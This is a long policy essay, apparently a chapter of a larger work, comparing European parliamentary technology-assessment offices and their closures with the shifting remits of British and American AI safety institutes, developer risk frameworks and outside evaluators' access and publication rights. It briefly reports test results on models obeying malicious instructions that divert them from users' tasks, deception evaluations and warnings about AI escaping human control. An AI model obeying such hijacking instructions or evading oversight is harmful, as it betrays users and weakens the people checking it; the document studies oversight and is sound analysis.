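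In 2012 the Danish board lost its state grant, and at the end of that year the Flemish parliament closed its own institute. Both had worked with the public as well as with politicians, but the politicians who made the decisions mostly gave reasons other than the breadth of this work.

### Five ways of sharing control

The fullest comparison of these bodies is by Ganzevles and van Est (2012), in *TA Practices in Europe*. It was part of PACITA, an EU-funded project to help more countries start technology assessment. Ganzevles and van Est treat each body as a go-between for parliament, government, science and society, and score how much say each of the four has in nine matters, including the body's funding, board, work programme and staff. Of the 15 possible combinations of one or more of these groups, they found five in use.

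| Who has the most say | Bodies |
|---|---|
| Parliament | France, Finland, Greece, Italy |
| Parliament and science | Germany, the United Kingdom, Catalonia, OTA until 1995 |
| Parliament, science and society | Flanders until 2012, Denmark from 2012 |
| Science and government | Austria |
| All four | The Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the US Government Accountability Office |

The boundaries between the groups are not firm. The study's summary puts the European Parliament's technology panel in the second group, but its last chapter puts the panel in the first. The study also weights all nine matters equally, so a say in who reviews a draft counts as much as a say in the budget. Ganzevles and van Est acknowledge that the scores are partly subjective.

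The models describe who controls a body, not how broad its scope is. All eight bodies the study examined closely could look at any technology and its effects on society. They differed mainly in whether they gave advice and whether they spoke to the public or only to politicians.

Insiders wrote much of the study. Two of the German chapter's three authors worked at the institute that runs the German office, and a project manager at the Flemish institute helped write the chapter about it. They knew how the institutions worked, but they also had reason to present their employers' projects as successes.

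### Germany's neutral office

German politicians argued about their office for about 16 years. Employers feared a bureaucracy that would delay innovation, while the Greens feared an office that would help promote new technology to the public. The Greens wanted an academy for public debate, and the Social Democrats wanted a parliamentary commission with its own scientists. Each would have needed 40 to 50 researchers. In 1989 the majority voted for the Christian Democrats' plan, a much smaller unit that the other parties could tolerate.

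The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, known as TAB, opened the following year. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract with parliament, and the office's director chooses the staff. Politicians choose the topics and approve the final reports. A group of rapporteurs, one from each party, prepares both decisions. The group decides by consensus, so a majority cannot order a study to embarrass the opposition.

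TAB's reports usually set out options and leave the choice to parliament, though Ganzevles and van Est also mention policy recommendations in its work on nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. People who disagree about such subjects still seem to trust the office. A representative of an environmental group called its reports the only unbiased source on genetic engineering, and a science journalist said he usually went to TAB for the scientific background to a political dispute.

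To keep this trust, the office avoids some subjects. According to the study, the need for consensus may keep the most contentious topics off the list. Neutrality also makes TAB less interesting to newspapers, which prefer a clear position.

### Politicians as authors, and four-page briefings

The founders of the French office considered a division of labour much like the separated review described earlier, in which scientists would do the analysis and members of parliament would then draw the conclusions. According to Ganzevles and van Est, the members soon decided that this could not work. They thought that turning scientific results into policy conclusions was a political act, but that nobody could do it well without knowing the subject in depth. They therefore took responsibility for the whole report, with help from civil servants and outside experts.

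A French rapporteur who has spent months questioning engineers will understand the uncertainties better than a minister who reads two pages about them. This is a good objection to any procedure in which the decision-maker sees only a summary. The rapporteur also answers to voters, so nobody can complain that an unelected expert made the value judgement. The drawback is that the same person handles both the evidence and the politics. If a deputy with a nuclear plant in the constituency writes a reassuring report on reactors, readers will have trouble telling whether the evidence or the politics shaped it.

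The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for briefings of about four pages, which staff write after interviewing experts and then send to outside reviewers. The briefings cover social and ethical questions as well as science, but they make no recommendations. A member of parliament can read one on the way to a debate, which was seldom true of OTA's reports. Four pages are enough to report that people disagree about embryo research, for example, but leave little room to assess their reasons.

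The French and British offices have no formal evaluation procedure, so it is hard to say which arrangement gives parliament better advice.

### The Dutch and public debate

The Rathenau Instituut began in 1986 as a bureau of at most five people that commissioned academic research. Its first reports were for the science minister, and outsiders found its role unclear. In 1990 it made parliament its main audience, and after an evaluation in 1992 it took on the task of contributing to public debate, including debate about ethics. By the end of 2010 it employed 54 people, but only 16 worked on technology assessment. Many of the others studied how Dutch science was organised.

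Evaluators repeatedly told the institute to become more visible. It responded by hiring researchers who could act as public intellectuals, training them to deal with journalists, and taking what its own staff called a more provocative approach. Its reports sometimes call openly for political action, usually by the government. Members of parliament can then use these reports to question ministers.

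The government pays for nearly all of this, but the money passes through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and the institute has its own board, which gives it some protection when a report displeases a minister. It is less protected from internal pressure to attract attention. Researchers there have to accept that managers or the communications department will reframe their findings before publication. Editing can make a report clearer without changing its findings, but an editor who needs a headline has a motive to drop the qualifications. The institute tries to prevent this by having researchers, managers and communications staff agree on the message together.

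### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology thought that public debate should influence the advice itself. Its director, Lars Klüver, described an approach that treated everyone in society as some kind of expert with a right to contribute. About half of the board's projects involved citizens. Its best-known method was the consensus conference, which usually went as follows.

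The organisers chose a subject that politicians would soon have to decide on and that involved disputes about both facts and values. A planning group of people with different views checked the background material for bias. The organisers then wrote to a large random sample of adults and picked about 14 of those who replied, mixing ages, occupations and regions and excluding anyone with a professional interest in the subject.

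The panel met for two weekends to learn the basics. Its members wrote the conference's questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. This gave the panel considerable power. If the organisers had planned to discuss whether modified maize was safe to eat, the panel could also ask who would own the seed.

The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public and the press. The experts gave their answers on the first day. On the second, the panel cross-examined them and then withdrew to write its report, often working late into the night. Its members looked for conclusions they could all support. On the last day they read the report aloud, and the experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the conclusions. The organisers then sent the report to parliament.

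### Why citizens' judgements might count

The argument for this procedure is that politicians, unlike technical experts, have the authority to decide what risks other people should bear, but may not know what those people would think if they had the facts. Opinion polls mostly record what people think without the facts. A citizen panel is meant to show what a varied group of people conclude after hearing the evidence and one another's objections. Parliament still makes the decision, and members who reject the panel's view have its published reasons to answer.

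A panel of 14 cannot represent a country the way an election does. If the organisers drew its members at random, a minority making up a tenth of the population would have no one on the panel almost a quarter of the time (0.9^14 is about 0.23). Organisers can balance a panel by age or region, but not by opinions they never asked about. A panel's report is therefore weak evidence of how many people hold a view, but better evidence of which arguments hold up under questioning by people with no stake in the answer.

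The search for agreement can also hide disagreement. Ganzevles and van Est say that participation is well suited to showing the range of opinion in a society but rarely establishes a consensus. A panel under pressure to finish by morning may agree on a vague sentence that nobody quite believes. Norway's biotechnology advisers deal with this by publishing minority views, and a citizen panel could do the same.

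Consensus conferences can also fail to influence decisions. The Dutch borrowed the method in 1993 for a debate on genetically modified animals. They came to think that clarifying what citizens wanted was not enough to change decisions, and began to spend more effort on people who already had influence. Flanders had more success. Its institute held Belgium's first consensus conference, a 2002 pilot project on genetically modified food, and the Flemish parliament then passed a resolution based largely on the results. A resolution is only a request to the government, but it shows that members had read the panel's report and were willing to endorse much of it.

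### Counting influence

Assessors had long disagreed about what counted as success. In 2004 a European project called TAMI (Technology Assessment: Methods and Impacts) proposed sorting the possible effects of an assessment into nine categories. An assessment can add to what people know, change their attitudes or lead them to act, and each of these effects can concern the technology itself, its place in society or public policy. For example, a report that shows members of parliament why two groups disagree adds to their knowledge of society, while one that leads to a new law produces action on policy.

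The scheme is useful because it includes kinds of success other than a new law. But it also makes failure hard to prove, because somebody will learn something from almost any report, and an office can always claim to have changed the debate. Download figures have the same weakness. The Danish board's most popular report, on open-source software in government, was downloaded close to 500,000 times, but that doesn't show what any reader did next.

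### A plan for Danish energy

The Danish board's best-documented success began in 2004, when energy companies complained that they could not plan without knowing what politicians wanted. The board set up a panel of about 20 members of parliament from every party, and a steering group of ten people from companies, research, environmental groups and public authorities. The politicians chaired four public hearings.

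The project set targets for 2025 of halving oil use compared with 2003 and carbon dioxide emissions compared with 1990. The members of parliament then asked for one concrete scenario that would meet both. Specialists from four institutions built a computer model to work out which mix of energy savings, wind power, biofuels and electric vehicles would do it, and other experts checked the calculations. Because the value judgement was made openly before the modelling, the modellers could show what halving emissions would take without having to prove that half was the right amount.

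All the parties supported the scenario, and it informed their negotiations on a national energy strategy in 2007. The Danish climate commission of 2008 to 2010 also drew on the work, and other researchers used the model for the Baltic region and Poland. In TAMI's terms, the project changed attitudes and contributed to action. But Danish policy might have been the same without it, because high oil prices and international climate talks were pushing politicians in the same direction.

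Neither group included lay citizens. The board was famous for its citizen panels, but here its influence came from bringing politicians and the industry together and giving them a calculation they could all use. That supports involving the people who will make the decision, as the French do, but it doesn't show whether ordinary Danes would have chosen the same targets.

### Power cuts in Germany

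In 2008 four members of the German parliament, each from a different party, asked what would happen in a long, widespread power cut. TAB's researchers looked at water, food, hospitals, telephones, transport, banking and prisons. They left out nuclear power stations because they expected a quarrel over nuclear power to overshadow everything else, and doubted they could get reliable information about the plants' emergency plans. They also left out the possible causes of a power cut.

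The report reached the rapporteurs at about the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and journalists got hold of it before parliament had approved it. Within weeks, some were using it to argue against closing Germany's nuclear plants quickly and others to argue for local renewable energy, although the researchers had avoided this subject, the most political in German energy policy.

The rapporteurs then disagreed as well. One wanted the report to give more prominence to renewables and to draw conclusions for a law that parliament was revising. Another flatly refused. After an extra meeting, TAB's staff proposed small changes to what they called critical sentences, and everyone approved the result. Ganzevles and van Est present this as consensus working well, and the substance of the report did survive. But politicians had negotiated over the wording of an expert report before the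 public could read it. The office would have lost little by also publishing the draft, so that readers could judge whether the changes mattered.

About 90 people registered for a public meeting on the report that May. The interior ministry sent copies to many of the authorities that deal with disasters, and officials acknowledged how little they knew about private companies' plans. Water suppliers alone numbered about 5,200, and some firms had refused to give TAB details. By 2012 the report had made people more aware of the danger and put it on the agenda of several authorities, but no new law had followed. The study did achieve the main aim of the members who asked for it, which was to raise the alarm.

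### Why Denmark ended the grant

On 15 November 2011 all the parties in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve, bringing it to 986 million. According to Bill L 79, published by Folketinget, they paid for this partly by ending the board's grant, and the board would therefore close. The grant was about 10 million kroner a year, or a thirtieth of the increase.

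The science minister, Morten Østergaard, gave the same reason when the parliamentary committee questioned him, writing that the closure arose from the need to find money for the reserve and that a fixed grant to any successor would defeat the purpose. He also rejected the board's suggestion of a special fund for studying the social effects of technology, saying that research councils could decide for themselves whether to pay for such work.

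In the speech introducing the bill, which Folketinget also published, the minister gave one official reason that was not purely financial, a wish to release the field that the board had looked after. He may have meant that other organisations should be free to take it up. The phrase is vague and contains no accusation that the board had strayed beyond its task.

Politics may still have made the board easier to give up. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a set of profiles from the European network of these bodies, connects the change to ten years of growing division between left and right. Parties that no longer looked for common ground had less use for independent advice, and over five years they asked the board for far fewer hearings.

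Hostility from one political side doesn't explain the decision, however. A right-wing government had tried to close the board in 2001, and parliament kept it open with a smaller budget. The 2011 government consisted of the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party, the same parties that the three politicians who led the campaign to create the board in the 1980s had come from.

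The board's supporters protested at once. EPTA (2011) praised it in an open letter as a pioneer of the consensus conference. Burchardt, Feist and colleagues (2011) wrote *Statement for the parliamentary hearing* on behalf of every party group in the German parliament, urging the Danes to evaluate the board before deciding on its future. Folketinget (2012) compiled a list of the protests that January, including a statement by 114 staff at Roskilde University. An environmental group on the list found it doubly ironic that politicians had involved no one in the decision to close a body meant to involve citizens.

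The board replied that the deal covered only the grant, so parliament could keep the law and find the money elsewhere from 2013. It had asked for an international evaluation in 2010 and 2011 because its legal basis was 15 years old. An evaluation would have been the obvious place to raise any concern that its work was too broad.

The minister still introduced the bill on 1 February 2012, according to the Folketing committee's report, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). On 20 June a private non-profit foundation took over the board's work. It received about €1 million towards the costs of the change and was to fund itself through paid projects, with an expected turnover of about half what the board had with its grant. Politicians cannot abolish the foundation, but it lost the public money that had let the board start projects nobody had commissioned.

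### Why Flanders closed its institute

The Flemish institute had stronger formal protection. Parliament created it by a unanimous vote in 2000, housed it in the parliament building and filled half of its board with politicians. Three independent academics evaluated it favorably after five years, though they wanted it to have closer ties with parliament.

In November 2010 parliament set up a working group on the future of this institute and two others attached to parliament. The Green member left the following May, complaining that the group had made up its mind too early. On 24 October 2011 parliament's governing bureau accepted the group's conclusions and decided to close the institute by the end of 2012.

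Ganzevles and van Est report two decisions. A committee of politicians and scientists, on the Catalan model, would take over advising. The research would stop, because the bureau thought a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better. This objection concerns parliament's role as a funder, and it would have applied equally to an institute that studied only engineering.

Other pressures also contributed to the closure. Flemish politics had moved to the right in 2009, budgets were tight, and some members still thought of the institute as a project of the Social Democrats and the Greens, who had lost influence. But every party except the Greens approved the closure, including the Social Democrats.

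The breadth of the institute's work may have done it some harm. In the same month that parliament set up the working group, the institute held a three-day festival in the parliament building about life in a digital society. It offered workshops, debates, artistic performances and about 30 demonstration stands, alongside a serious study of people who lacked digital skills. About 300 people came on the main public day. Few members of parliament attended the awards evening, and fewer than five sat in the audience on the other two days. The study led to a well-attended committee hearing but no resolution. The chapter, co-written by someone who worked at the institute, acknowledges that such projects invite the criticism of "too much input, too little impact", but leaves open whether the festival contributed to the closure.

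The evaluators' earlier advice suggests that the institute's weakness was simply that too few members relied on it for their own work. A member looking for savings might also have taken the festival as proof that the institute had strayed from its purpose, but there is no evidence that anyone on the working group argued this.

The Catalan plan soon fell through. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and much of the budget to VITO, a technological research institute. That September, it was still undecided whether VITO would also have to encourage public debate.

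The director of the Flemish institute was among those who signed the letter defending the Danish board, 25 days after his own parliament had decided to close his institute.

### Breadth and survival

Most of these bodies were still operating in the mid-2020s, including the French, German, British, Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss ones. The Danish foundation was still organising citizen panels. The table compares the bodies that worked mainly for parliament with those that also had a duty to the public.

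| Body | Main audience | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States | Parliament | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| France | Parliament | Survived |
| Germany | Parliament | Survived |
| United Kingdom | Parliament | Survived |
| European Parliament | Parliament | Survived |
| Denmark | Parliament and public | Lost its grant in 2012 and became a foundation |
| Flanders | Parliament and public | Closed in 2012, with its research moving elsewhere |
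| Netherlands | Parliament and public | Survived |
| Norway | Parliament and public | Survived |
| Switzerland | Parliament and public | Survived |

Two of the five bodies with a public role lost their place, compared with one of the other five. If the Danish parties had found their 10 million kroner elsewhere, each group would have lost one, so the difference is too small to base a rule on.

Other kinds of breadth predict closure even less well. The range of subjects can't explain the closures, because the surviving bodies also covered social effects. Giving advice doesn't explain them either, since the Dutch institute survived despite calling for political action and OTA closed even though it avoided recommendations.

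The record of closures fits somewhat better with the idea that these bodies survive when politicians use them regularly, as they did not with OTA. In the first three months of 2010, TAB received 67 requests for studies, far more than it could handle, and they came from almost every committee of the German parliament. In Denmark, by contrast, requests for hearings were falling, and in Flanders members stayed away from the institute's largest event. This evidence is limited, however, because there were only three closures and most of the information on use comes from the bodies' own staff.

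Agreement between the parties does not always protect these bodies. German politicians credit it with keeping their office safe through changes of government. But the Danish board had admirers in every party, and all the parties still agreed to end its grant in a budget deal. Nearly all the Flemish parties agreed to close their institute. The Swiss technology assessment centre survived without agreement between the parties. A right-wing party proposed abolishing it in 2009, and two-thirds of parliament voted to keep it.

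## How the scope of AI safety bodies has changed, and how far the parliamentary record applies to them

Critics of parliamentary technology assessment usually complained that it had spread into subjects where it didn't belong. Governments have both narrowed and widened the scope of their AI safety institutes. Within two years of founding them, Britain had removed bias from its institute's scope and added crime, and the United States had told its institute to look for foreign propaganda.

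### What Britain's institute stopped covering

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the institute planned to evaluate misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

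On 14 February 2025, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

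The institute's daily work may have changed little, if it had never done much on bias. But its published remit also matters to people outside it. Before February 2025, a campaigner who suspected that an unreleased model discriminated against disabled people could ask the institute why it had not checked. After that, the institute could answer that checking was another body's responsibility.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science and technology. He said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Neither, as he described them, involves testing frontier models before release. These programmes therefore don't seem to fill the gap that defenders of narrow institutes argue other agencies will cover.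 If Larch's prescription errors fell mostly on one minority, hospitals might find out only after they had started using the model.

The change removed a subject from the institute's work without making that work more technical. A tester can count how often a model wrongly rejects qualified job applicants at least as precisely as a biologist can score its help with a pathogen. Kyle made the change because he thought other harms were more serious and fitted what the public expected of such a body. That is an ethical and political judgement, which a minister is entitled to make, and it helps that he made it openly, in a letter to an elected critic.

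Kyle also kept risks from the models themselves in scope, although a strict reading of "security" might have excluded them. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he told Onwurah that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this.

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw this as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems could endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. If that is right, an institute devoted to security should examine the government's uses of AI as closely as criminals' uses.

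By late 2026 the institute had moved closer to the centre of government. The government's page for the AI Security Institute places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This is a technical finding about the evidence, but it also bears on whether anyone should build those systems. Burnham called for an international agreement in 2027 on keeping AI under human control.

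Some people already want the institute's remit to grow again. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the institute help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems, for instance by setting the requirements that testers of critical infrastructure must meet. They acknowledge that this would exceed its present role and call for a "conscious political decision" to widen it. This is a better way to expand than scope creep, because Parliament could debate the change before it happened. They would leave certification to Britain's existing accreditation service. An institute that both promoted an industry and certified its members would have reason to overlook a firm's weaknesses.

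### The American centre and Chinese models

In June 2025 the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. If applied strictly, "demonstrable" could exclude the future loss of control that Kyle had made a point of keeping.

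Lutnick also told the centre to investigate "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of America's adversaries. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) was more specific, calling on the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The same list of actions included deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk management framework of NIST, the standards agency to which the centre belongs. The administration was therefore narrowing the domestic risks its officials should consider while asking them to examine political content from abroad.

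The centre's first big report on Chinese models mixed security tests with political measures. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and the centre also warned about censorship. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) gives some of the figures. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less, on average, than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

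Only the first of these is a security finding in the ordinary sense. A company could lose its files if an attacker hijacked its AI agent. The price comparison might help a buyer choose a model, but it has nothing to do with safety. It also came from a department whose job includes promoting American business, so it warrants some of the caution readers would apply to a company's review of its own product.

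The political measure is harder to judge. Once testers have agreed on the questions and the correct answers, counting misleading replies is technical work, and people who rely on a model for news have good reason to want the count. But the administration asked the centre to look for only one government's talking points. Suppose a Chinese model repeats 20 of Beijing's claims and none of Washington's, while an American model does the reverse. On a test of Beijing's claims alone, the Chinese model scores 20 and the American model scores zero. Those scores would be accurate, but a reader in Brazil might want to know about both governments. The centre could have covered both by adding a list of Washington's claims.

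Readers can also easily confuse the two kinds of result. One comment that Axios quoted described Chinese models as "easier to subvert" and more likely to push party narratives, as if these were parts of one defect. The two problems need different remedies, because better defences against hijacking would not stop a model from repeating propaganda, and an uncensored model could still obey an attacker.

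The centre continued with both kinds of test for a while. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, included scores in mathematics and other subjects along with a "CCP alignment score". The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when users wrote in Chinese, and 7 per cent when they wrote in English. Its answers in Spanish and Arabic showed very little censorship. This was useful because an importer who had heard only that Chinese models were censored would have overestimated the problem for Spanish-speaking customers, and because the centre published a result that partly favoured the Chinese model.

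CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models had narrower aims. CAISI set out to assess the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and to compare it with earlier American and Chinese models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which dealt with hacking. Britain had told its institute not to focus on freedom of speech, so cyber tests were an obvious subject for the two bodies to share.

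They were also fast, which mattered because a careful report a year later would have been little use to a bank trying to prepare. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. After that, anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it.

### Findings that nobody published

A narrower scope does not guarantee that findings reach the public. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the American centre tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

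In 2026 the problem became more general. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House recently had staff report to it informally. Critics fear that White House officials will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

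This looks more like the case of the French biotechnology council, whose presidency the government left vacant, than a dispute over ethics. The administration had asked for the tests of Chinese politics, and nothing suggests that they caused the centre's trouble.

In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, is also the only Republican behind the October bill to rebuild OTA. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or redirect the centre. But it would not guarantee funding, since OTA has existed in law without staff for three decades.

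### Persuasion in three frameworks

Developers also change their scope. The clearest case is persuasion, the risk that a model could shift what large numbers of people believe or do. Three developers have each put it in a different place.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. To be tracked, a risk now had to meet several conditions, including that the harm be severe and that it be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Persuasion was still not tracked when OpenAI began rewriting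 the framework in August 2026.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had included persuasion and manipulation in the first version of its framework, published that July with the consultancy Concordia AI. That framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. In the laboratory's first round of tests, most models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, and it tested for persuasion again in an updated assessment in February 2026.

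Researchers can measure at least part of the hazard of persuasive AI, and a developer could set a threshold on it. Britain's AI Security Institute kept studying persuasion after it gave up bias, and its website features its large study of the subject, published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

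The disagreement is more about which harms belong in a framework for catastrophes. Suppose a million voters discuss an election with a chatbot and 2 per cent of them switch from one candidate to the other. Each of those 20,000 voters takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the gap between the candidates moves by 40,000 votes. That could decide a close election without killing anyone or destroying any property. It would be hard to fit under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but Google DeepMind and the Shanghai laboratory might well count it.

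OpenAI's choice is defensible. Elections recur, newspapers can expose a campaign, and a company can ban a propagandist's account, whereas a pandemic offers fewer chances to correct a mistake. But moving a hazard out of the framework also changes what happens after a bad test. A threshold obliges the company to add safeguards or stop, while a ban on political campaigning restricts what customers may do without making the model less persuasive. OpenAI's capability thresholds therefore don't show how persuasive the company was prepared to let a model become.

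### Where the parliamentary comparison holds and fails

People who worked in parliamentary technology assessment had seen similar changes. Ministers changed the British institute's scope in a morning, much as Congress's board had overruled OTA's early directors about what to study.

The people who receive the advice are very different, though, and so is what they can do with it.

| | Parliamentary body | Review of an AI model |
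|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Elected members of several parties | Executives of the company that built the model, and sometimes ministers |
| Their interest in the answer | Mixed, with parties watching one another | The company usually gains from release |
| Evidence | Mostly open to outsiders | Largely confidential |
| Time | Often a year or more | Often weeks |
| Effect of a bad result | Politicians may ignore it | It can stop a launch |

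The table simplifies in places. The British parliamentary office writes four-page briefings, and OTA sometimes worked from secret material. Government institutes fall between the columns, since they don't sell models but can't halt a launch themselves.

AI safety bodies also answer to the executive rather than the legislature, which weakens the comparison with parliamentary offices. The German office has a rapporteur from every party, so the opposition can complain if the majority suppresses a report. No opposition politician sits on the committee that decides what the American centre publishes, and members of Congress had to write to ask why the reports had stopped.

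METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a four-week assessment window. An assessor with a month has less chance of catching an error than OTA had, yet the error may matter more, because a false alarm can stop a company's launch and a missed danger can put a dangerous model on sale. No parliamentary body could block anything, so their five decades of history offer no evidence about how experts behave when they can block something. Stanford's panel, which held up grants, is a closer comparison, though a very small one.

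### Access, redaction, delay and the right to publish

For a parliamentary office, independence mostly meant protection from the party in power. An outside assessor of an AI company has to negotiate for more basic conditions, starting with access to the evidence.

OpenAI's earlier external testing gave outsiders limited access. For GPT-5, outside teams applied their own methods to particular questions, such as how well the model could deceive or plan laboratory work, and OpenAI supported independent tests on early versions of its models. Such testing can reveal a great deal about a model but much less about the company. If Larch's filters failed for nine days, for example, a tester with access only to the model would probably never find out.

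Anthropic offered something much closer in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI set terms for the four groups it was letting inside. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

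On paper, METR has a stronger right to publish than OTA, which needed its board's approval for a full assessment. The bank comparison also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator and can demand documents by law, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

Britain's institute is a government body, but it can't compel companies to share models either, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute took 17 days to regain access. A tester can lose much of the time available for a pre-release review to a delay that long. Parliament could fix part of this with a law, though a British law might do little about a request from the US government.

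Redaction is unavoidable, because a full account of a model's help with weapons would serve as instructions for making them. But readers need to be able to tell how much the gaps affect the conclusions. METR's pilot report states at the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to guess whether the redactions matter. A company could do the same in its own reports by having an outsider write that statement.

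For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on this private evidence, which lets readers separate claims anyone could check from claims only METR could.

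Delay may prove the most troublesome of OpenAI's terms. Suppose an assessor finishes ten days before a launch and OpenAI asks for a 30-day delay. Even if the text is unchanged, the public would read the report 20 days after the launch, too late to use it to argue against releasing the model. There are good reasons for some delays, such as giving engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. The terms only let OpenAI ask, so the assessor could refuse, but one that hopes to be invited back next year might agree.

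### Lessons that carry over

Who chooses the questions matters in almost the same way for AI safety bodies as for parliamentary ones. If an assessor and OpenAI agree on a scope limited to deception, and the worst problem turns out to be leaky filters, the assessor may never examine them. Germany's remedy was to give every party in parliament a say, which has no equivalent inside a company. But an assessor could publish which subjects it asked to study and which of them the company declined, without revealing trade secrets.

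The case for publishing disagreements also applies to AI safety bodies, and is stronger there because outsiders can't examine the evidence themselves. German politicians negotiated over the wording of the study of power cuts before anyone could read it, and the French council broke up partly over a dissent it didn't print. METR (2026) avoided both mistakes in its review of Anthropic's February report. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone who suspects that Anthropic persuaded METR to change its opinion can compare them. It also promised to publish again if changes in Anthropic's final text affected its opinion.

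Parliamentary bodies seem to have survived when politicians used them regularly. This lesson applies well to government institutes but poorly to reviewers inside a company. A prime minister who asks for the British institute's advice and publishes it gives his ministers a reason to keep funding it. Larch's developer, under its own rules, can't release the model without a review, so its reviewers needn't worry about going unused. The greater risk to them is that a launch everyone else at the company wants can't go ahead without them.

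Setting out options without recommending one is the parliamentary practice that applies least well to AI safety bodies. It suited OTA because its readers answered to voters. The British institute can reasonably tell Burnham what the evidence shows and leave the choice to him. But an assessor who does the same for a chief executive leaves the choice to someone with a product to sell, and the other people it affects have no vote. That strengthens the case for letting outside assessors state whether they think a risk is tolerable, in a signed passage separate from their measurements. METR's staff have no more right than a chemist to decide for the public, but they don't profit from the launch, and the public would at least hear from someone who had seen the evidence.

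Citizen panels on the Danish model take too long for a month-long review, but they could help set thresholds, which change less often than models do. A panel could spend six months considering how persuasive a chatbot should be allowed to become, and testers could apply its answer to every model released in the following two years.
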